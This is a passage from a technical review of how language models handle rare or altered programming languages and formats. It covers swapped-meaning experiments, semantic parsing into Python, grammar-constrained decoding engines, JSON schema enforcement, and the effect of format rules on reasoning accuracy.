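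| Habit in favour of `if` | s for even odds | s for 99% `when` | Chance of `when` if s is 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 99.98% |
| 50 to 1 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 83% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 33% |

A prompt that nearly always overrides a model's 50-to-1 preference for a familiar form over the one the grammar requires will fail two times out of three when that preference is 10,000 to 1. If a program has 20 such choices and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the program will be valid 82% of the time. If the chance is 83%, it will be valid only about 2% of the time.

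This example is only an illustration, because the numbers are invented, it ignores every other token, and a real model may not simply add the two influences together. Still, it leads to the testable prediction that when a model reads a program, a familiar symbol with a new meaning should cause more errors than a completely new symbol, which has no usual meaning to override.

### Swapped Python functions

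The best tests of this explanation keep the task the same and change only how familiar it is. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and put a line before each that swaps the names of two built-in functions. Here is a small example of the same kind:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_length(x):
    "Print the number of items in x"
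```

After the swap, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct continuation is `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`. Both are valid Python, so this tests whether a model follows a changed meaning rather than a grammar.

The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the two versions. Every model, including GPT-3 and Codex, gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the gap was wider for larger models. CodeGen models with additional Python-only training also did worse than the models they were built from, as we would expect if habit is the problem, because more Python strengthens the habit. The test may exaggerate the effect, though, since the original functions were public and some could have been in the training data word for word.

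Chat models had to choose between the two complete programs, so guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's models of the time scored 10–18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%.

*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeats the test on newer models. GPT-4o mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1 nano scored 2.80%. Asking for a chain of thought raised these scores to only 1.90% and 14.35%. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% when tested on a tenth of the questions. The questions had been public since 2023, so DeepSeek-R1 may have seen some of them in training, but the two low-scoring models may have seen them too.

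### Altered rules and improbable answers

Familiarity affects many tasks besides programming. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a default rule in each of 11 tasks. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 34 + 35 is 70, and for programs in "ThonPy", which is identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals.

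Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rule. In the base-9 task, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers correctly but gets the sums wrong has understood the rule but failed to apply it. A model's ability to explain a rule from a grammar in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will follow that rule throughout a program.

Habits from pre-training can also interfere when the task is ordinary but the correct answer is an unusual string. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be sensitive to the probability of the answer even in tasks with only one right answer. A shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is a good test because the decoding steps are the same for every message.

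In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of messages when the answer was very probable text, but only 47% when the answer was very improbable. A correct line in a rare language is usually improbable text too, so a model could be able to produce it and still write something more common.

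Reasoning helped o1-preview with rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letter, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. The accuracy gap returned on harder tasks. When given words that all began with "i", o1-preview was clearly worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

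### Swapped operators and new symbols

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of the toy example's prediction in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each statement does, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version of the rules, familiar operators trade meanings, so `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords.

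This program shows how the swap can change an answer:

```
i = 1;  n = 10;  ans = 0;
while ((i * i) <= n) {
  i = (i + 1);
  ans = (ans + 1);
}
```

With the usual meanings, the loop runs three times and `ans` ends at 3. With the swapped meanings, `*` divides and `<=` means "at least". The first test, whether 1 is at least 10, fails, so the loop never runs and `ans` stays at 0. A model that keeps using the usual meanings will still answer 3.

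The table shows the percentage of 162 short programs for which each model got every variable right. The rules were in small-step notation, which describes each tiny step of a calculation separately.

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
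| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Swapped meanings reduced accuracy more than new symbols did for every model in the table, as expected from the toy example. The effect was almost absent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least with short programs. But on automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini's accuracy was 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. As with o1-preview, a bias toward patterns common in pre-training may return on harder tasks even when it seems to be gone on easier ones.

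A later study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), appears to find the opposite. It used the same small language but asked models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols.

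The difference probably comes from the task. One-sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were split equally among five errors, such as dividing by zero or using `break` outside a loop. The swap affects division but does not change `break`, `continue`, the remainder operator or variable declarations, so a model could ignore it and still get about five-sixths of the programs right (83%). The three best models scored between 71% and 81% with swapped meanings, so they may have been largely ignoring the swap. New symbols, by contrast, replaced `break` and `continue` as well. One of the three, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, fell only from 99% to 98% with new symbols under one notation, but to 77% with swapped meanings.

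Both studies test how models read programs, but new keywords could cause more trouble when models write them. A model reading a new symbol has no old meaning to override, whereas a model that must start a conditional with `v_pipo` may still tend strongly to write `if`. However, meaningless keywords made no detectable difference in RoboGrid.

### Python in place of a specialised language

If habit is the problem, a developer could avoid it by choosing an output language that matches the model's habits. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, tried this with requests from GeoQuery, SMCalFlow and Overnight. Semantic parsing means translating a request into a program. The researchers built Python versions of the three systems, so that a model could answer the same request in either language. A request to book a meeting in the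 library on Monday would look roughly like this:

```
Original:    (Yield :output (CreateCommitEventWrapper :event ( ... )))
Simplified:  CreateEvent(AND(at_location(library), starts_at(NextDOW(MONDAY))))
Python:      api.add_event(Event(location="library", starts_at=[ ... ]))
```

GPT-3.5 received ten solved examples. Some prompts also described the available functions and the types of data they accept. The table shows how often the program gave the right result when run.

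| Test | Original language | With description | Python | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 37.6% | 61.0% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| SMCalFlow | 42.9% | 40.7% | 58.0% | 69.2% |
| SMCalFlow, new combinations | 7.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| Overnight | 34.0% | 38.8% | 62.8% | 64.5% |

In every row, Python without a description scored higher than the original language with one. Program length doesn't explain this, because GeoQuery's Python programs averaged 115 characters, while the originals averaged 49.

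Python's popularity would be an obvious explanation, so Bogin and colleagues tried other languages. They took each language's share of the Stack, a large collection of code from GitHub, as an estimate of how common it is in training data. These are results on GeoQuery with a description (or, for SQL, the layout of the database):

| Language | Share of the Stack | Ordinary test | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
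| JavaScript | 19.6% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| SQL | 4.9% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| Python | 2.5% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Scala | 0.1% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| GeoQuery's own language | – | 61.9% | 44.8% |

Scala did at least as well as JavaScript, which is almost 200 times as common. Bogin and colleagues conclude that resemblance to ordinary code matters more than frequency. Their result with the simplified calendar language supports this. The language is rare, but its function calls look like those in popular programming languages. With a description, it scored 63.9% on new combinations, compared with 22.0% for the original calendar language.

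The simplified calendar language is also shorter and less deeply nested, which could explain some of the gain. But when the researchers shortened Overnight's language by 42% while keeping its unusual bracketed style, accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary test, so brevity alone was evidently not enough to improve it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Bogin and colleagues converted the JavaScript and Scala programs to Python before running them, which could have hidden some syntax errors, although they checked that the conversion was faithful. Also, 0.1% of a huge collection is still a lot of Scala code. The result shows that more exposure adds little once a model has been trained on plenty of code in a language, but it doesn't show that a language with almost no public code is equally easy.

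Resemblance and frequency are also related. A model that has seen very little of a language can still have learned useful patterns for it if the language works like Python or Java. The important factor seems to be how often the model has seen the patterns it needs, in any language. The same resemblance causes errors where the languages differ, as when GPT-4.1 wrote a chained comparison in PyOPL.

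### Other explanations for the failures

Rare formats often have other disadvantages that could cause the same failures. Each of these explanations makes a different prediction:

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The language is hard in itself | Changing only the familiarity of its symbols makes no difference |
| Its symbols split into awkward tokens | Symbols that are single tokens close the gap |
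| Post-training never practised it | Practice at following new rules closes the gap without more pre-training |
| The documentation is incomplete | Full documentation closes the gap |

Difficulty matters, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 31% of the very long programs written with their usual symbols. But it can't explain the results with swapped Python functions, where the correct program has the same structure as the wrong one.

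Rare formats may also be more fragile because they take more tokens. A common word like `while` is usually one token, but a rare symbol may be several. In the short programs that Thimmaiah and colleagues used, the Caucasian Albanian symbols raised the median length from 81 tokens to 142. The researchers therefore repeated the test with symbols that are single tokens for GPT-4o mini, but this didn't help. With a chain of thought, the model's accuracy went from 21.8% to 19.3% under one notation and from 18.1% to 16.9% under the other.

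That evidence comes from one weak model, and the 18.1% baseline doesn't match the 38% in the paper's main results for what appears to be the same condition. But Marinov and colleagues also used single-token symbols and still found large losses. Neither study asked models to write the symbols, so awkward tokens could still cause errors in output.

The evidence on post-training is mixed. In the first test of swapped functions, the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did worse than the base GPT-3 models. DeepSeek-R1's 94.0% suggests that training in reasoning can overcome the same habit, but DeepSeek-R1 also differs in size and pre-training from the models that failed.

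The two Llama models in the table of operators give a cleaner comparison because they share the same pre-training. Training on DeepSeek-R1's output raised accuracy by 12 points with the usual symbols and 11 with new ones, but accuracy with swapped meanings stayed at 2%. So this training helped the model trace programs but not override familiar meanings. Training directly on tasks where the rules change might help with that, but neither study tests it.

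Incomplete documentation can't explain most of these results either, because the prompts stated the rules in full. Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked whether the models could match each formal rule with a description in plain English, and most did so almost perfectly. In some cases, adding the rules lowered accuracy. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 32B traced 50% of ordinary programs correctly with no rules in the prompt and about 30% with them, although the rules only confirmed the usual meanings.

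The notation used for the rules can also matter a lot. QwQ 32B scored 7% on swapped meanings with small-step rules but 71% with the K framework, which describes the same language in fewer, larger steps. A developer whose model ignores a rule could therefore try writing it in another notation before concluding that the model's habit is too strong.

In everyday programming, missing documentation is probably a bigger problem. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) measured how often four small coding models called functions that don't exist. The average was 12.75% for public software libraries and 85.25% for functions specific to one project. The paper attributes the lower rate to the libraries appearing often in training data and the higher rate to a lack of context. But a project's own functions are both rare in training and hard to guess without their definitions,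 so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### Counting a format in the training data

A direct test of rarity's effect would count how often each format occurs in a model's training data and compare the counts with the model's rate of valid output. This is possible for models whose developers publish their training data, but such studies are hard to find. Researchers usually infer rarity from a proxy, such as a language's number of public repositories or its share of the Stack.

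Results can depend on how a study estimates how common a programming language was in pre-training. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) found that GPT models did better in languages with more updates to GitHub repositories. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) instead used what was known about LLaMA's training data and found no relationship between a language's share of that data and the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. Neither study measured how often a model follows a grammar. Popular languages also tend to have better documentation and appear more in post-training, so even a clear correlation wouldn't show that pre-training was the cause.

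It is difficult to count how often a format appeared in pre-training, even when the data are public. Infini-gram, a search index for training data, counts exact matches for a sequence of tokens. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that this count is only a minimum, because it misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks. The count also depends on how the query is worded. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), searches for famous academic papers returned an average count of 661 with one form of the query and 18 with another. Formats are even harder to count, because the same format can contain almost any words. Searching for `CreateEvent(`, for example, would find code in many unrelated languages and miss every calendar command that starts differently.

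The nearest evidence is about individual functions. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) sorted functions for cloud services by how common they are and asked models to complete calls to them. Only 32.2% of the calls that IBM's Granite-Code-20B wrote for the least common group were valid, and 59% of the invalid ones named a function that doesn't exist. An invented name suggests that the model didn't know the right one, which is a different problem from knowing a rule and failing to follow it.

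## What does enforcing the grammar during decoding fix, and what does it leave?

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the grammar, so a model that knows a rule but sometimes fails to follow it should do much better with it. Researchers can therefore measure how often a prompted model breaks the grammar on its own by comparing the validity of its outputs on the same tasks with and without constrained decoding. Errors that remain under full enforcement have a cause other than syntax.

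### One step of constrained decoding

Suppose a user of the calendar assistant wants a meeting with Jean's manager, and the model has written `CreateEvent( (attendee_? Jean`. With invented probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'s` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `)` | 0.20 | yes | 0.80 |
| `and` | 0.15 | no | 0 |
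| `Bob` | 0.05 | yes | 0.20 |

The legal tokens had a total probability of 0.25, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.25. In practice, it does this by setting the score of each illegal token to minus infinity before the softmax step, as *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) explains. The legal tokens keep their relative odds, so the bracket is still four times as likely as `Bob`.

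The model will now probably close the bracket, producing a valid command that invites Jean instead of Jean's manager. To get the right command, it had to write `FindManager(` before the name, and ordinary constrained decoding can't go back to add it.

The hard part is finding the legal tokens quickly. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and they don't correspond neatly to the symbols of a grammar. One token might be `))`, which is legal only if two brackets are open, so the software must track every open structure. Dong and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of Llama 3.1's tokens need this full check for JSON, and their software checks the rest in advance. Several token sequences can also spell the same text. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `[[[`, which can be one, two or three tokens.

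Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the legal tokens for a Java grammar in about 2.4 microseconds per step, compared with 1,352 for the fastest earlier engine tested in the paper. Preparing the grammar takes about half a minute for an average JSON schema, but over an hour for SQL with some models.

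### The same tasks with and without enforcement

Enforcement greatly helped the LLaMA models that Geng, Josifoski and colleagues tested in 2023. After seeing eight solved examples, the models had to mark the phrases of a sentence with nested, labelled brackets. The largest model, with 33 billion weights, produced a valid structure for 64.2% of sentences without enforcement and 100% with it. Its score for correct phrases rose from 42.9 to 54.6 out of 100, but specialised parsers score above 95. Enforcement guarantees only the rules in the grammar, so a looser grammar that checked the brackets and labels but not the words left 27.7% of structures invalid.

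A grammar can also give a model new information. In another of their tasks, the models had to extract facts using only names from a database, and the grammar contained all 2.7 million names. The same model's score rose from 17.5 to 36.0 with the grammar, but no prompt could have listed all those names, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of how well prompting works.

Li and colleagues published a more direct comparison in August 2026. Three very small models wrote JSON for 99 requests, each with its own schema, and SQL for 1,034 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which for JSON means an exact match with the reference.

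| Model | JSON, no enforcement | JSON grammar enforced | Schema enforced | SQL, no enforcement | SQL grammar enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 28.3 | 29.3 | 56.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Enforcing the general grammar of JSON gained at most one correct document per model, while enforcing the schema gained between 3 and 28. So these models mostly went wrong over fields and types, not brackets and commas, much as Verma's larger models did. (Li and colleagues removed code fences before marking.)

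Enforcing the SQL grammar added less than two percentage points to any model's score. Li and colleagues don't report how many queries were valid, but *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) does for larger models on the same questions. Without enforcement, 99.2% of Qwen2.5 7B's queries were valid and 61.4% gave the right result. Even perfect enforcement could therefore have corrected less than 1% of the queries. The other wrong queries were valid SQL but returned the wrong result. Most of Codex's errors on GeoQuery were of this kind too.

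Chavan's September 2026 study reports both validity and content for five small models. The content score measures whether the model extracted the right values and called the right functions. The table compares ordinary output with output under XGrammar.

| Model | Valid | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.7% → 99.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% → 100% | 87.1% → 94.3% |
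| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% → 100% | 92.9% → 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

There were only 14 tasks, and each model had at most three invalid outputs to correct. But the improvement in content shows that the models often had the right information in the wrong form. For example, two models had written receipt prices as text, and when XGrammar forced them to use numbers, every price was right.

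One task asked for two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B only ever wrote the search, and enforcement didn't help because the schema accepted output with just one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Schema rules that engines do not enforce

Many real schemas contain rules that an engine can't enforce. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng and colleagues tested six engines on thousands of schemas from GitHub and other sources. The table shows the percentage of schemas for which each system produced a valid document. Every system except OpenAI's used Llama 3.2 1B, with two solved examples in the prompt.

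| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

Enforcement usually helped, but even the best engine failed on 59% of the largest schemas. Outlines did worse than the model alone on all three GitHub sets, mainly because it often exceeded the time limit. OpenAI's system rejected most schemas. It accepted only 9% of the largest ones, but produced a valid document for each of those.

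An engine that meets an unsupported rule can reject the schema or ignore the rule. In the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 categories of rule, Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories but allowed invalid documents in only one. XGrammar rejected schemas in 3 categories and allowed invalid documents in 38. Ignoring a rule is riskier if the developer doesn't know the engine is doing so. If an engine ignored the 40-character limit on `note` in the earlier entity schema, the model would have to follow it from the prompt alone, and we have seen how often models overrun such limits.

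These results date from early 2025, and engines have improved since. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, XGrammar correctly accepted or rejected every document for 1,000 schemas. But they had excluded schemas their own conversion program couldn't handle, which probably removed many of the hardest ones.

### Outputs that run out of tokens

Constrained decoding normally checks that some valid ending exists, but not that the model has enough tokens left to reach it. Suppose a model has written `CreateEvent( (attendee_?`, each symbol is one token, and four tokens remain. `FindManager(` is legal here, but choosing it leaves only three tokens for a name and three closing brackets, so the command will be invalid even though every token was legal.

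Collura and colleagues built a decoder, SWYB, that calculates how many tokens each choice would need to finish the output and blocks any choice that can't finish within the token limit. In the example, it would block `FindManager(` but allow `Jean` or a closing bracket. They tested it on 100 JSON requests with a limit of 120 tokens. With each of three models, all of SWYB's outputs fitted their schemas, compared with between 77% and 90% for other engines.

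They argue that the other engines failed because they couldn't plan ahead, and that extra tokens don't help. Their own figures only partly support this. With Outlines and Qwen2.5 7B, the share of documents that were readable JSON rose from 95% at 120 tokens to 100% at 512, so a higher limit fixed the unfinished documents. The share that fitted the schema rose from 89% to 93% and was still 93% at 4,096 tokens. The remaining 7% were complete, readable documents, so they can't have run out of tokens. More likely, the engine didn't enforce every rule in their schemas.

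Collura and colleagues don't report whether SWYB's JSON was correct, although the test set has reference answers, which Li and colleagues used. Correctness matters here because a decoder can finish a document in time by leaving things out. In Collura and colleagues' SQL tests, a simplified SWYB that followed one draft at a time produced 100% valid SQL with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 22.1% of the queries gave the right result, compared with 53.8% for the model without enforcement. When the model's most likely token was illegal, the decoder substituted one taken from the grammar, and the rest of the query went wrong. Following four drafts in parallel raised accuracy to 60.4%.

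### How blocking shifts the probabilities

Even when an engine enforces every rule, blocking tokens one step at a time can change which valid output the model produces. In the small language for controlling lights, suppose a command must start with `on` or `off`. The model gives `on` a slightly higher probability, but mostly because `on` could begin an English phrase like "on the left". The probabilities are again invented.

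| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending if nothing is blocked | Both together | Share of the model's valid outputs | Share with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `on` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| `off` | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

If we let the model write freely and discarded the invalid outputs, 86% of the valid ones would start with `off`. Blocking allows both first words because both are legal, so the model starts with `on` 60% of the time, and the software then forces it to complete a command it would rarely have written.

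Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this distortion. To avoid it, a decoder would have to weight each token by the chance of a valid ending:

```
correct weight of a token = P(token) × F(token)
```

F is the probability that the model, generating without constraints, would finish with a valid string after that token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this "expected future grammaticality". Ordinary blocking in effect sets F to 1 for every legal token, which is harmless only if F is the same for all of them.

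The shift can be very large. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured it with Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 (blocking changes nothing) to 1 (no overlap with the correct probabilities). The shift was 0.996 for short strings of balanced brackets and between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 possible documents. In a toy model whose exact probabilities they could calculate, blocking produced longer and more deeply nested bracket strings, with an average length of 5.85 symbols instead of 2.77.

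The bracket result is an extreme case, because Qwen3-8B had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string without blocking. If a prompt makes valid endings likely whichever legal token comes next, F is close to 1 everywhere and the shift should be small. This is a reason to state the grammar in the prompt even when software enforces it. But stating it helps only if it makes valid endings likely. When Nie and colleagues asked for brackets in a second test, they found an equally large shift.

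F, the probability that the model will complete a given beginning into a valid string, is very hard to calculate exactly for most grammars, so researchers estimate it or avoid it. Park and colleagues' method generates many samples and lowers the probability of beginnings that led to invalid strings. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this becomes slow when many different errors are possible, because the method has to discover each one separately. *AdapTrack* (2025) lets the decoder go back and try another path when blocking invalid tokens has removed much of the model's probability.

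This kind of correction restores the model's own relative probabilities for valid outputs, but the most probable one may still be wrong. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues found that in two of their tasks, the LLaMA models' most probable valid output was always an empty string. The empty string took a single token, while a real answer needed a long sequence in a format that was unnatural for the models. Favouring longer outputs solved the problem.

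### Do format rules harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a set format, and that stricter formats generally do more harm. But a format can interfere both through the request in the prompt, which can change how the model works through the problem, and through blocking during decoding, which can push the model away from the tokens it would have chosen.

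Their results for GPT-4o mini help separate the two. "JSON mode" guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields, and the last column shows results with a full schema enforced. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several prompt wordings.

| Task | Ordinary text | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
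| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Asking for JSON lowered mathematics scores by 7.4 points. Blocking tokens to enforce the schema then recovered 4.5 of those points and did no harm in the other two tasks. Most of the smaller differences are within the normal variation between prompts.

JSON mode did worse, perhaps because it doesn't fix the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo joined the last letters of words in JSON mode, it wrote the `answer` field before the `reason` field every time, so it answered before reasoning. A schema that put `reason` first would have prevented this.

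Some of the other losses look like failures of format rather than reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% in mathematics when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of Haiku's JSON replies on this task could not be parsed, which is enough to explain most of the drop, though they say parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses they found.

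Geng and colleagues summarise a reply by Will Kurt, who blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They then repeated the three tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Kurt's prompts, asking for a JSON object with the reasoning first. In mathematics, the model got 80.1% right without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. None of the four engines lowered accuracy on any task. The best results came from the engine of the Guidance project, through which Geng and colleagues released the benchmark. The experiment didn't include answers in ordinary text, so it can't show whether asking for JSON lowered accuracy.

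It isn't settled whether enforcement lowers the accuracy of small models. Chavan cites 2026 results from Galeone and colleagues in which enforcement made the output of models with 7 to 9 billion weights valid but lowered their accuracy in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B falls within that range, so size can't explain the disagreement. Differences in the prompts and schemas may explain it, since Kurt designed his to avoid the problem.

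A developer can avoid most of the risk by letting the model reason before any format applies. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format, and in most models accuracy was nearly the same as for ordinary text. Chavan describes a similar proposal by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which the model writes a free draft and then uses it to write a constrained version. Newer models that finish a hidden chain of thought before starting the formatted answer already do roughly this, so format rules probably reduce their accuracy less than they reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's.
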